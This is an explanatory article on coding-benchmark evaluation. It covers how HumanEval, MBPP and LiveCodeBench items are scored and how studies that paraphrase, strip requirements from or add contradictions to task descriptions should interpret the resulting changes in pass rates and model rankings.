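# Changing only the task description in coding benchmarks: what a change in pass rate shows

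## How coding benchmarks are scored and what changing only the description means

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems for measuring how often a language model writes working programs. Each problem, or item, pairs a written task with tests that a computer can run. The model reads each task and writes a program, and its score is the share of items whose programs pass the tests.

A model's score on a coding benchmark depends on the wording of the tasks as well as on the model. To measure how much the wording matters, researchers rewrite the task text, leave the tests and everything else unchanged, run the same model again and compare the two scores. Some rewrites paraphrase the text or add typing errors, which should not change what the program has to do. Others deliberately remove a requirement. In both cases, the researchers attribute any change in score to the new wording.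 How well that inference holds depends on how each task is built and scored.

### One item, from docstring to verdict

Many of these experiments start from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues released it with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which held solutions to many existing problems.

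In HumanEval/5, the model has to write a function called `intersperse`. The prompt starts with a signature, the line of Python that names the function and its inputs, which here are a list of whole numbers called `numbers` and a whole number called `delimeter` (the misspelling is original). Next is a docstring, the plain-English note that Python programmers put at the top of a function. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the docstring reads "Insert a number 'delimeter' between every two consecutive elements of input list `numbers`". Two examples then show that an empty list comes back empty, and that the list 1, 2, 3 with the number 4 comes back as 1, 4, 2, 4, 3. The model is given only the signature, docstring and examples, which together form the task description.

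The item has two more parts, which the model never sees. One is the reference solution, a program supplied with the item and known to pass its tests. For `intersperse` it returns an empty list if the input is empty. Otherwise it copies each number followed by the delimiter, and then adds the last number without one. The other part is the tests, of which this item has three:

| Input list | Number to insert | Required result |
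|---|---|---|
| empty | 7 | empty |
| 5, 6, 3, 2 | 8 | 5, 8, 6, 8, 3, 8, 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

A program must pass all three tests to get any credit. Three is low even for HumanEval, which averages 7.7 tests per item.

A coding benchmark may supply a model answer without comparing generated programs with it, because many different programs do the same thing. Earlier work made that comparison, often with BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs from their own model often scored higher on BLEU than correct ones, so they ran the code instead.

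The evaluation harness is the software that prompts the model, extracts its code, runs the tests and records the result. OpenAI's *human eval*, the harness for HumanEval, covers the later steps. It takes a file of model-written completions and marks each one as passed, failed or timed out. According to its instructions, some correct programs may fail if the machine is short of memory. Errors in extracting the code can also lower pass rates. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) had models return their code inside JSON, a structured data format, where line breaks are sometimes escaped twice. Unless the harness repairs them, pass rates drop to nearly zero for reasons unrelated to the models' programming.

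### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is pass@1, the share of items a model solves with a single attempt. Its generalisation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by having the model write n programs for an item, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass. The estimate for that item is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

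where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k programs that contain only failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for `intersperse` and three pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs and C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if one instead treats 0.3 as the true success rate and computes 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. The benchmark's score is the average of the item estimates. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one sample per item and 70.2 percent with a hundred.

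Experiments that rewrite task descriptions mostly report pass@1, often under greedy decoding, where the model picks the most likely next token at every step and writes one program per description. Each item then either passes or fails, so there is no per-item pass rate to estimate, and pass@1 is the fraction of items that pass.

Studies in this literature often use two other benchmarks alongside HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, built MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) from 974 problems written by crowd workers with basic Python knowledge. The description is usually one sentence. Each prompt also includes the problem's three tests, so a model can infer from them some of what a poor description leaves out. LiveCodeBench takes problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records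 when each was published. Researchers can therefore pick problems newer than a model's training data and limit contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in that data. Its descriptions are also far fuller than HumanEval's, which average 231 characters according to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026). A LiveCodeBench description typically has a prose statement, the permitted range of each value, a specification of input and output, and several worked samples.

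### Holding everything else still

The design has a compact formal statement. Write Y_i(d) for the result on item i when the model works from description d: 1 if its program passes the item's tests, 0 if not. Let d_i be the original description of item i and d′_i the variant, meaning the edited version. Over N items the effect of the rewrite is

effect = (1/N) × Σ [Y_i(d′_i) − Y_i(d_i)]

Each item adds −1 (pass to fail), 0 (no change) or +1 (fail to pass) to the change in the number of items passed. If 20 of HumanEval's 164 items go from pass to fail and 8 go from fail to pass, the pass rate changes by −12/164, a drop of 7.3 percentage points. The drop would be the same if 12 items went from pass to fail and none went the other way, so the better studies report both counts.

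Some studies divide the drop in score by the original score. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) calls this relative degradation. Falls from 80 to 72 percent and from 20 to 12 percent are both eight points, but the first is a relative degradation of 0.1 and the second is 0.4. Weak models look fragile on this scale partly because dividing by a low original score gives a larger result.

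The notation comes from causal inference, where Y_i(d) is a potential outcome. In medicine a patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody observes the other outcome from the same starting point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people cannot fully forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a model can answer afresh as often as one likes. Both terms in the bracket are therefore observable for every item. The comparison is also paired, made item by item on the same items. Wang's analogy is two students who score 50 and 60 percent. If they sat different years' exams, the second paper may simply have been easier. If they sat the same paper, the gap tells more. (A model can also give different answers to the same description, so one run of each version leaves some noise in the difference.)

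Akli and colleagues edit only the prompt and leave the reference solutions, tests and harness unchanged. They conclude that "any Pass@1 change can be attributed solely to the modified description".

The precaution is worth a lot. Scores move a long way when the judging changes and the descriptions do not:

- Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave HumanEval about eighty times as many tests and corrected its faulty reference solutions. GPT-4 fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent.
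- Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, ran the mirror image of a rewriting experiment on 63 repair tasks from real software projects. They took patches that the model Opus 5.5 had already written, kept the descriptions fixed, and graded the same patches with the tests as they stood before and after a round of repairs. Pass@1 went from 29.1 to 67.2 percent.
- In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a faulty build left one task's checking program without the correct answer to compare against, and it credited wrong outputs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives that task's pass rate as 53.3 percent before the fix and 36.7 percent after.

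Austin and colleagues noticed that some MBPP items were vague (one asked for the number of squares in a rectangle, with no further detail), and they edited and checked a subset by hand. On the 100 items that appear in both versions, their model's score rose from 63 to 79 percent. But the edits also fixed odd function signatures and tests that did not match the text, so the two scores don't show how much of the 16-point gain came from clearer wording.

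### Which part of the new text did it

When everything except the task description is held fixed, a change in pass rate can be attributed to the new description as a whole. The result doesn't show which feature of the description caused the change, though that is usually what people want to know.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes between the natural and isolated effects of an attribute of a text. The paper studies human readers, but the distinction also applies to task descriptions. The natural effect includes the effect of whatever language tends to accompany the attribute. In film scripts, for instance, humour tends to come with optimism, so readers' reactions to funny scenes are partly reactions to the optimism. The isolated effect is the difference the attribute makes when the rest of the text follows the same distribution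 with and without it. A rewriting experiment that swaps one description for another measures something closer to the natural effect.

One of the edits in Akli and colleagues' study makes vocabulary vaguer, but in the `intersperse` item it also changes other things. The edited description asks for a value to be put "between neighboring entries of the provided sequence", which is a fair paraphrase. But the edit also renames the function to `place_between`, renames both inputs and drops the type annotations showing that the list held whole numbers. When the team ran an extra version that paraphrased the docstring but kept the function's name, one small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, lost 3.1 points. It lost another 9.1 when the renaming was restored. Without the extra run, the whole 12.2-point drop would have looked like sensitivity to vague vocabulary.

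Renaming a function can also break the scoring. The record for this item lists `intersperse` as the entry point, the name the harness uses to find the function. A harness that still looked up the old name would fail a correct `place_between`. Scores after the renaming are much too high for this to have happened throughout the benchmark, so the harness presumably looked up the new names. But when an edit changes the signature, keeping the harness unchanged can itself affect the score.

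Changing a task description can also change its length. Jadhav and colleagues added instructions about output format, persona and urgency to HumanEval tasks, and they note that every added instruction also made the prompt longer. The effects also depended on the model and set-up. Combining instructions lowered the GPT-4o models' scores by several points more than the separate effects would predict, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did better when it had to return structured output. This contrast may partly reflect different settings, since o3-mini ran at a different temperature and with a larger token budget.

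### Programs that fit the description and programs that pass

Using the formula assumes that the tests score programs fairly for both versions of an item. A program is admissible for a description if it does what the description asks, whether or not it passes the tests. Let A(d) be the set of admissible programs for description d, and T the set of programs that pass the item's tests. Y_i(d) is 1 when the program the model writes from d is in T. Rewriting the description can change A(d) but not T.

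In an ideal item, the admissible programs are exactly those that pass the tests. This isn't true of `intersperse`, even before anyone edits it. A program that returns an empty list for any input with fewer than two elements is not admissible, because a list containing only 7 should be returned unchanged. The program still passes, because none of the three tests uses a one-element list. Liu and colleagues found a real case in HumanEval/58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but it passed the original tests. Reference solutions can also fall outside A(d). Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164, including a date checker that rejects the 31st of December because it is missing a pair of brackets.

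A description is under-specified when it leaves out a requirement that the tests still check. Akli and colleagues' under-specified variant of `intersperse` describes the task as inserting the number "into the input list", without specifying where. A program that adds the number to the end of the list satisfies that sentence but fails the tests. The variant keeps the worked example in which 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 4, 2, 4, 3, which rules that program out. But a program that inserts the number only after the first and second elements fits both the sentence and the example, and still fails the four-element test.

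The two main kinds of edit differ in whether they change the set A. An edit preserves meaning if A(d′) = A(d). Deleting a requirement makes A(d′) larger than A(d), but T still enforces that requirement, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model got anything wrong.

### How researchers make the variants

Nobody can list every member of A(d) when d is a paragraph of English, so whether an edit preserved the meaning, or removed exactly one requirement, depends on how carefully someone made and checked the edit. Akli and colleagues' procedure is typical of recent work.

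One pipeline starts with rules for three kinds of mutation, or deliberate edit: making the vocabulary vaguer, deleting one explicit constraint, and adding formatting noise such as typing errors and missing colons. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then writes the variants by applying these rules. Other pipelines rely less on the language model. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) uses BART, an older and smaller language model, to paraphrase each prompt five times, then orders the paraphrases by their measured distance from the original.

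Next, a second model acts as judge. Akli and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, reasoning that a model of a different design was less likely to share the writer's blind spots. It answers two yes-or-no questions about each variant: whether the edit followed its rule, and whether a real developer might plausibly have written the result. The judge found compliance of at least 99 percent for vocabulary and formatting edits, but 89 percent for deletions on HumanEval and 85 percent for deletions on LiveCodeBench. By the judge's count, then, about one in seven LiveCodeBench deletions did something other than remove exactly one requirement. These figures also make the process look slightly better than it is, because the team kept refining its instructions to the writer until the same judge's compliance scores passed 85 percent. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the variants, was also one of the ten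 models tested.

To guard against a lenient judge, three of the researchers read a sample of 100 variants. They agreed with the judge on 97 percent of the compliance questions and 86 percent of the naturalness questions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier check of ReCode, a collection of more than thirty automatic transformations meant to preserve meaning. Five annotators judged each of 150 pairs of original and altered items, and for 90 percent of the pairs, at least three of the five found the meaning exactly preserved. That is a good result, but one pair in ten lacked such a majority, and some of the effects reported in these experiments are only a few points.

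In the last step, each model writes a program from every variant, under the same settings as for the originals, and the harness grades it with the original tests. Akli and colleagues used one program per description and stopped any that ran longer than 20 seconds. Some descriptions yield no variant because they are too short or have no constraint to delete. A paired comparison must then drop those items or count them as unchanged. In their study, only six of a possible 3,657 variants were missing. If a rule applies to only a minority of items, this choice could change the result.

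## Rewording that is meant to keep the requirement: NLPerturbator and later studies

If an edit preserves the meaning of a task description and the pass rate still changes, the model was reacting to something other than the requirement. Early studies mostly used edits that were easy to automate. *ReCode* (2022), for example, alters docstrings, function and variable names, code syntax and layout. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked programmers whether they ever write such variations.

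### Edits that programmers recognise

The NLPerturbator team drew up 25 kinds of edit from 43 papers on robustness and from their own experience, then ran an online survey. Of the 57 people who answered, 52 had used language models to write code. Respondents saw an example of each edit and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether it might occur in practice. The team kept the 18 kinds for which "yes" was the most common answer. The share of "yes" answers for these ranged from 96.2 percent for replacing a word with a synonym to 50.0 percent for repeating a short word. The seven rejected kinds included swapping a letter for a random symbol ("func!ion") and three ways of scrambling letters. More than 70 percent of respondents said "no" to each of these four, although earlier robustness studies had used them. Most respondents also thought that slips occur together, so the team added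 three combinations, each pairing a keyboard typo with another slip.

Very small edits can change a program. HumanEval/16 asks how many distinct characters a string contains, regardless of case. StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, wrote a correct one-line program that lowercases the string before counting. When the sentence read "does it it consist of", StarCoder left out the lowercasing and failed. In an MBPP item about odd and even numbers, the edit changed "Write a python function" to "Can you write a python function", and a model called WizardCoder returned True where it should have returned False. Other edits had no such effect. When InCoder, an older model, read "List" for "list" in HumanEval/22, it renamed a variable and still passed. (These pairs are only illustrations, because the models sampled their programs with some randomness.)

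Software made the edits, and two authors read every result. They called a variant effective if the edit was of the intended kind and changed only the prose, and natural if a person might plausibly have written it. On HumanEval, 94.0 percent of variants were effective and 86.6 percent were natural. On MBPP, 96.7 percent were effective and 91.8 percent were natural. Some kinds of edit scored much lower. Only 51.2 percent of the rephrased HumanEval sentences were effective, since the paraphrasing tool sometimes did little more than drop a "the". Only 21.3 percent of the HumanEval synonym substitutions looked natural. One that failed changed "odd" to "queer" in a task about odd numbers. The authors rewrote every failed variant by hand before testing any model on it. Neither label directly measures whether an edit kept the meaning, though a synonym that changes the meaning usually looks unnatural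 too.

Six open models then wrote 15 programs per prompt. Averaged over all the edits, pass@1 fell from 31.8 to 30.9 percent on HumanEval and from 47.1 to 46.2 percent on MBPP. Some of the averages by kind of edit:

| Edit | Example | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Extra space between words | | 31.3 | 46.7 |
| Repeated short word | "function to to replace" | 31.0 | 47.0 |
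| Keyboard typo | "Writr a function" | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| Synonym | "find" becomes "locate" | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Rephrased sentence | "Given a list of numbers, print the even numbers" | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| Instruction turned into a question | "Can you print even numbers" | 30.3 | 44.2 |

The average fall of 4.8 to 6.1 percent given in the paper's abstract is relative, not in percentage points, and covers only one kind of edit, turning instructions into questions. The largest single fall was also under that edit, when InCoder's score on MBPP dropped from 19.7 to 15.6 percent. The synonym figures in the table above are recomputed from the six models' scores because the averages printed in the paper (18.3 and 27.7) do not match those scores. The printed averages would make synonyms look like by far the most harmful edit.

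All these scores are outdated as measurements of models. The best of the six models solved 43.9 percent of HumanEval, about half the share that Liu and colleagues recorded for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Why other studies find more damage

A fall of about one point is hard to reconcile with *Brittlebench* (2026), where word-level edits to HumanEval prompts brought pass rates close to zero. *Brittlebench* attributes this to models copying the altered words into their programs, which then would not run. Chen, Li and colleagues edited only the prose. When models can copy an edit into their code, the experiment measures copying as well as understanding.

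The scoring rule also affects the result. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ReCode produced five random versions of each edit and scored the model on its worst result. Adding versions can lower such a score but never raise it, even if the average result stays the same. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) look for the smallest change that breaks the output. They sort the variants of a task by distance from the original, run the model on each in turn and stop at the first failure. The results clearly ranked four older models, which were less robust on complex tasks and on topics such as multi-threading. But because the search continues until something fails, the failing variant may no longer describe the same task. The method can therefore find weak spots, but it doesn't estimate how much ordinary rewording lowers the pass rate.

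### Whether model rankings survive

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models. If every model lost a point, the comparison would be unharmed.

NLPerturbator found the same ranking of its six models on the original descriptions as on the average over the edits, on both benchmarks. A single edit can still change the order of two models with close pass rates. On MBPP, WizardCoder led StarCoder 57.1 to 56.0 percent, but trailed it by a point when the edit swapped adjacent words.

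Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, found much the same. They applied ten mutation strategies to the 164 HumanEval items, with up to ten variants per item and strategy, which produced 12,834 variants. Five models wrote ten programs for each variant. Every model's average pass rate fell, from 68.0 to 64.4 percent for the strongest (DeepSeek) and from 7.9 to 6.6 percent for the weakest (InCoder), but their ranking did not change. Code Llama and CodeGen, which started 0.2 points apart, switched ranks only when the team counted each model's best variant of each item, and the scores were then 26.2 and 26.0 percent.

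That swap is weak evidence, because the best of several noisy scores is high partly by luck. If a model solves an item half the time whatever the wording, and it writes ten programs for each of ten variants, the best variant will show a pass rate of about 74 percent on average. One of Code Llama's entries is also suspect. Its pass@1 reportedly rose by 19.7 points when GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions as summaries, but the average absolute change is listed as 11.2, and it cannot be smaller than the rise.

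*Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough work on rankings. The researchers edited a different part of the prompt, the template that wraps every item in a benchmark with general instructions, section headings and separators. For each of eight tasks, such as predicting a program's output or writing test cases, they made 99 variants of the template and ran ten open models on the original and every variant. They used GPT-4o to propose the edits, used software to reject longer paraphrases whose measured similarity to the original was too low, and checked the rest by hand.

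To see whether the versions agreed on the order of the models, they used Kendall's W. It treats each template as a judge who ranks the models:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of templates (100) and n is the number of models (10). Each model has a total, the sum of its ranks over all the templates, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every template gives the same order of models and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

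W was between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven of the eight tasks, so the overall order was fairly stable. It was only 0.30 on the remaining task, deciding whether a function contains a defect. In the examples the paper prints for this task, accuracy ranges from 0.42 to 0.58. With only two possible answers, the models were probably close to guessing, which leaves little real difference to rank.

Similar models were much harder to rank. On one test-writing task, W was 0.94 across all ten models but 0.06 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 alone. With two models and no ties, W equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of templates on which the first model scores higher, so a W of 0.06 means that one model was ahead on about 62% of templates and the other on about 38%. A benchmark with a single template would have shown one of them as better, and a different template could easily have reversed the order.

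Individual scores changed a lot. Changing "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:" cut the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama's score from 0.78 to 0.46 on one task and raised Mistral-7B's from 0.50 to 0.55. Such swings are larger than NLPerturbator's averages. One likely reason is that NLPerturbator made a separate random edit to each item, so gains and losses partly cancelled out over the benchmark, while a template edit changes every item in the same way. Hardly any phrasing worked well for models in general. The ten best templates for two different models overlapped only slightly more than two random sets of ten would have.

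### Using reworded prompts to get better programs

A model that fails a task under one wording can pass it under another. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) therefore treats sensitivity to wording as an opportunity, and Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *SPARK*. In their system, GPT-4o rewrites a description in up to fourteen ways, for instance by changing verbs, capital letters or the function's name. A coding model then writes programs and test cases from the original and the variants. The system restores the original function names where necessary, runs every program on every generated test and groups the programs that pass the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, so four programs that pass five tests (20) beat six programs that pass three (18).

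On LiveCodeBench, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 61.4 percent with the original prompt to 67.3 percent with all of SPARK's mutations. Little of that gain came from rewording, since an older method called CodeT, which selects programs in the same way but uses only the original description, reached 66.6 percent. Over nine pairings of model and benchmark, SPARK with all its mutations beat the best alternative three times, tied twice and lost four times. It never lost when the team picked the mutations on one benchmark and used them on the others. The headline gain of 4.1 points compares SPARK's 29.7 percent with CodeT's 25.6 percent, in a case where the plain prompt scored 29.1 percent. The largest gain over the strongest alternative was 3.5 points.

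SPARK's results compare a single attempt with a system that pools many attempts, so they don't show that a paraphrased description has a higher pass rate than the original.

### Separating edits that come together

Akli and colleagues needed an extra run to distinguish the effect of new vocabulary from that of a new function name. A factorial design separates such effects by testing every combination of the changes.

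Jadhav and colleagues tested every combination of their three additions to the HumanEval prompts: output format (none, JSON or XML), persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and urgency (none, moderate or extreme). They ran all 164 items in each of the 27 conditions on five OpenAI models and graded with HumanEval+, which has a larger test suite. Each output format appears with every mix of persona and urgency, so comparing the formats' averages over their nine conditions gives the effect of format with the other two factors balanced.

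For GPT-4o-mini, whether asking for JSON helped depended on what else was in the prompt. With nothing else added, the request raised its score from 73.8 to 79.3 percent, so someone who tested only that edit would have concluded that JSON helps. But averaged over all personas and urgency levels, the JSON conditions scored 75.4 percent and the conditions without a format scored 78.1.

The team measured this dependence with an interaction term:

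I = Y − (B + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

B is the score with the plain prompt, each Δ is the change from one addition alone, and Y is the score with all three. For JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency, adding the separate changes to B gives a predicted score of 85.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini. It scored 73.2 percent, so I, the difference between the actual and predicted scores, is −12.2 points. The paper calls this degradation, but the score was only 0.6 points lower than with the plain prompt, and six of the eight triple combinations did better than the plain prompt.

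The forecast also depends heavily on B, the plain-prompt score. Each Δ is a difference from B, so I equals Y minus the three single-addition scores plus 2B. Any error in B therefore counts double in all eight interaction terms. For GPT-4o-mini these terms average −7.6, and a plain-prompt score that was 3.8 points too low, or about six items, would be enough to produce that. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8 percent with the plain prompt, and each kind of addition raised its score by 20 to 30 points. It's hard to believe that a persona makes a model that much better at Python. Something may have gone wrong in the plain condition, perhaps when the harness extracted code from free-form answers. Such a fault would affect the averages over nine conditions much less.

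### The control for experiments that delete information

Deleting a requirement also rewords the description. The new sentence is shorter, and often a language model wrote it in its own style. If a deletion lowers a model's pass rate by 10 points, and a paraphrase of the same items by the same writer lowers it by 2, then about 8 points can be attributed to the missing requirement. This assumes that the two effects are additive, which the factorial results give some reason to doubt. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies the same logic to general benchmarks, using validated paraphrases to separate the effect of wording from the effect of a harder question.

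The control has to change the text about as much as the edit it is compared with. Akli and colleagues treat formatting noise as a practical lower bound, and it lowered their models' scores by 1.5 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. But a few typing errors change a text much less than rewriting a sentence does. In the ten-strategy study, DeepSeek fell from 68.0 to 65.4 percent when the descriptions had typos and to 60.1 percent when GPT-4o paraphrased them. If an experiment deleted part of the description and used only typos as a control, the further 5.3-point drop that came from paraphrasing would be mistaken for an effect of the deletion.

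Even a careful paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, but this affects the score only if a program can satisfy the new text and fail the old tests. Taherkhani and colleagues drew 500 of their 12,586 mutated descriptions at random, and three team members judged each one. They found 96.4 percent equivalent to the original, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The rate was lowest, at 79.6 percent, for rewrites that turned instructions into questions. Some of these replaced firm requirements with questions and left the model to choose which details to implement. The same kind of edit had the largest average fall on MBPP in NLPerturbator, so lost meaning may account for part of that fall, even though the rewrites were repaired by hand.

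The 96.4 percent figure depends on the judgement of the three raters, who agreed on equivalence only 88.9 percent of the time. They also counted every deliberately misleading function name as equivalent. That is correct if the name is not part of the requirement, but the name may still mislead a reader.

At these rates, changes in meaning could explain only part of the 7.9 points that DeepSeek lost under paraphrase. Suppose 3.6 percent of the variants changed the task, as in SPARK, that these were spread evenly over easy and hard items, and that the model failed every one of them. A model that passes 68 percent of the original items would then lose 2.4 points. Under the same assumptions, nearly 12 percent of the paraphrases would have to be faulty to account for DeepSeek's whole drop, more than three times SPARK's rate. Wang and colleagues report no equivalence check of their own, however,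 so the true rate is unknown.

Faulty variants could fully explain a small fall in pass rate. In NLPerturbator, the average pass rate on HumanEval fell by 0.9 points from a base of 31.8, and a fall of that size could occur if just 3 percent of the variants were faulty.

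## Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions

Researchers who paraphrase a description or add typing errors try to leave the required behaviour unchanged. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP but kept the original tests, and pass rates fell much further. GPT-4 solved 73.8 percent of HumanEval with the original descriptions, 45.1 percent with incomplete ones, 34.8 percent with ambiguous ones and 6.7 percent with contradictory ones. The team concluded that code models lack robustness to poor descriptions. How far that is right depends on the defect, because a program can fail the original tests while doing exactly what the damaged description specifies.

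### Three defects from requirements engineering

The defects come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with working out and writing down what a program must do. Larbi and colleagues define them as follows:

- A description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, for example because its wording is vague.
- A description is incomplete if it does not define the program's response to every class of input in every situation that can arise. It may leave out a parameter or an edge case.
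- A description is contradictory if some of its statements conflict, such as two incompatible demands on the output.

Incompleteness in this sense is broader than under-specification, because a missing detail counts even if no test checks it. By this strict standard, most one-sentence MBPP descriptions are incomplete before anyone edits them.

GPT-4 wrote an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory variant of each task description, and was later one of the models tested. The instructions it received included a definition, guidelines and an example for each defect. The example of incompleteness replaced a request to sort a list of integers in ascending order with a request for a function that "takes a list and returns a sorted version".

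Five researchers, ranging from a master's student to postdocs, then each read the whole dataset. They judged 85 percent of the variants natural, meaning a real user might have written them, and found the intended defect in 93 percent. The team repaired the rest by hand, for instance by removing a parameter or adding a conflicting example, and resubmitted them until the reviewers accepted all of the variants. The team did not ask the reviewers whether the original behaviour was still a reasonable reading of the new text.

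Task 14 of MBPP shows all three defects. The original asks for a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism.

| Version | Description | What the model's program did |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Asks for the volume of a triangular prism | Computed the area of the triangle and multiplied it by the length |
| Incomplete | Leaves out "triangular" | Took the area of the base as an input |
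| Ambiguous | Speaks of a "three-sided form stretched across a distance" | Computed the area of a triangle only |
| Contradictory | Mixes a request for code output with one for a textual formula | Returned both |

The program for the incomplete version takes the area of the prism's base as an input. That is a sensible answer to a description that doesn't mention triangles, because the volume of any prism is its base area times its length. The paper calls the program useless, but it fails because the tests supply the measurements of a triangle. The program for the ambiguous version looks more like a misreading, since it ignores a distance mentioned in the description.

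### Pass rates and errors

Seven models wrote one program per description under greedy decoding. These are the pass@1 scores, in percent, for four of them, with averages computed over all seven:

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
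| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.6 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| HumanEval | Code Llama 7B | 37.8 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 4.3 |
| HumanEval | Average of seven | 67.7 | 45.5 | 40.4 | 6.6 |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 43.8 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| MBPP | Code Llama 7B | 31.9 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| MBPP | Average of seven | 42.1 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 17.0 |

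The paper summarises these results as drops of 20 to 40 points. This range is too low for contradictory descriptions on HumanEval, where drops run from 33.5 to 77.5 points, and too high for several MBPP results.

Most of the failing programs still ran. The team reports a "runnable but incorrect" rate, which for GPT-4 on HumanEval rises from 24.4 percent with the original descriptions to 53.7 percent with incomplete ones, 64.6 percent with ambiguous ones and 89 percent with contradictory ones. The team defines this rate as the share of running programs that fail a test, but nearly all the printed figures match the share of all programs that run and fail. The two calculations give nearly the same result for GPT-4, because almost all its programs ran. For Qwen2.5-32B on contradictory HumanEval descriptions, however, the printed figure is 73.2 percent, while the stated definition would give about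 90. The team takes these rates as a sign of deep semantic misunderstanding, but a model that correctly followed a changed description would also produce programs that run and fail the tests.

The team also sorted 3,114 errors from the programs that crashed. They linked each defect to its own kinds of error, but the evidence for these links is weak. Incomplete descriptions account for 14 of the 17 "NotFoundErrors" (82.4 percent). The team associated contradictory descriptions with NameErrors and ValueErrors, but the original descriptions produced more of both than the contradictory ones did.

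TypeErrors made up 2,573 of the errors, or 83 percent. Python raises a TypeError when, for example, a function receives the wrong number of inputs. Incomplete descriptions produced 37 percent of the TypeErrors and contradictory ones 12 percent. This difference fits how GPT-4 made the variants. Incomplete ones often omit details of the inputs, while contradictory ones often keep the original sentence and add a clause.

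Programs written from the original descriptions also raised TypeErrors, more than a fifth of the total. On MBPP, 22 to 30 percent of the programs that the six open models wrote from the originals crashed. The MBPP descriptions printed in the paper are single sentences that seldom state exactly what the function will receive. Austin and colleagues supplied this information by including the tests in their prompts. If Larbi and colleagues left the tests out, their "clear" condition was already under-specified, which would help explain why GPT-4 solved only 38.6 percent of the problems in that condition.

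### What a failed test means for each defect

One HumanEval item shows how loosely the labels can fit. Item 27 asks for a function that swaps upper and lower case, so that "Hello" becomes "hELLO". The variants differ from the original in these ways:

- The incomplete variant still asks for both swaps. It loses only the function's signature and the example.
- The ambiguous variant asks for letters that "normally stand tall" to crouch, and the reverse. This is a riddle, but it has one obvious solution.
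- The contradictory variant asks for small letters to become capitals while existing capitals stay as they are. Nothing in that conflicts. It is a different task, whose correct answer for "Hello" is "HELLO", and a correct program will fail the tests.

For contradictory descriptions in general, a drop in pass@1 doesn't show a weakness in programming. In one MBPP variant, the task is to return the n smallest items in a dataset, "but return one item only". No program can do both unless n is 1, so the set A(d′) of admissible programs is empty. When the added clause only changes the task, as in the letter-case item, A(d′) has members, but none of them passes the tests. In both cases, a model can pass only by disregarding part of the description. GPT-4 did so on 11 of the 164 HumanEval items, and a higher number would not obviously have been better. On MBPP, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B kept 26.7 percent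 under contradiction, while the stronger Qwen2.5-32B kept 14.7 percent. The smaller model may have ignored the added clauses more often.

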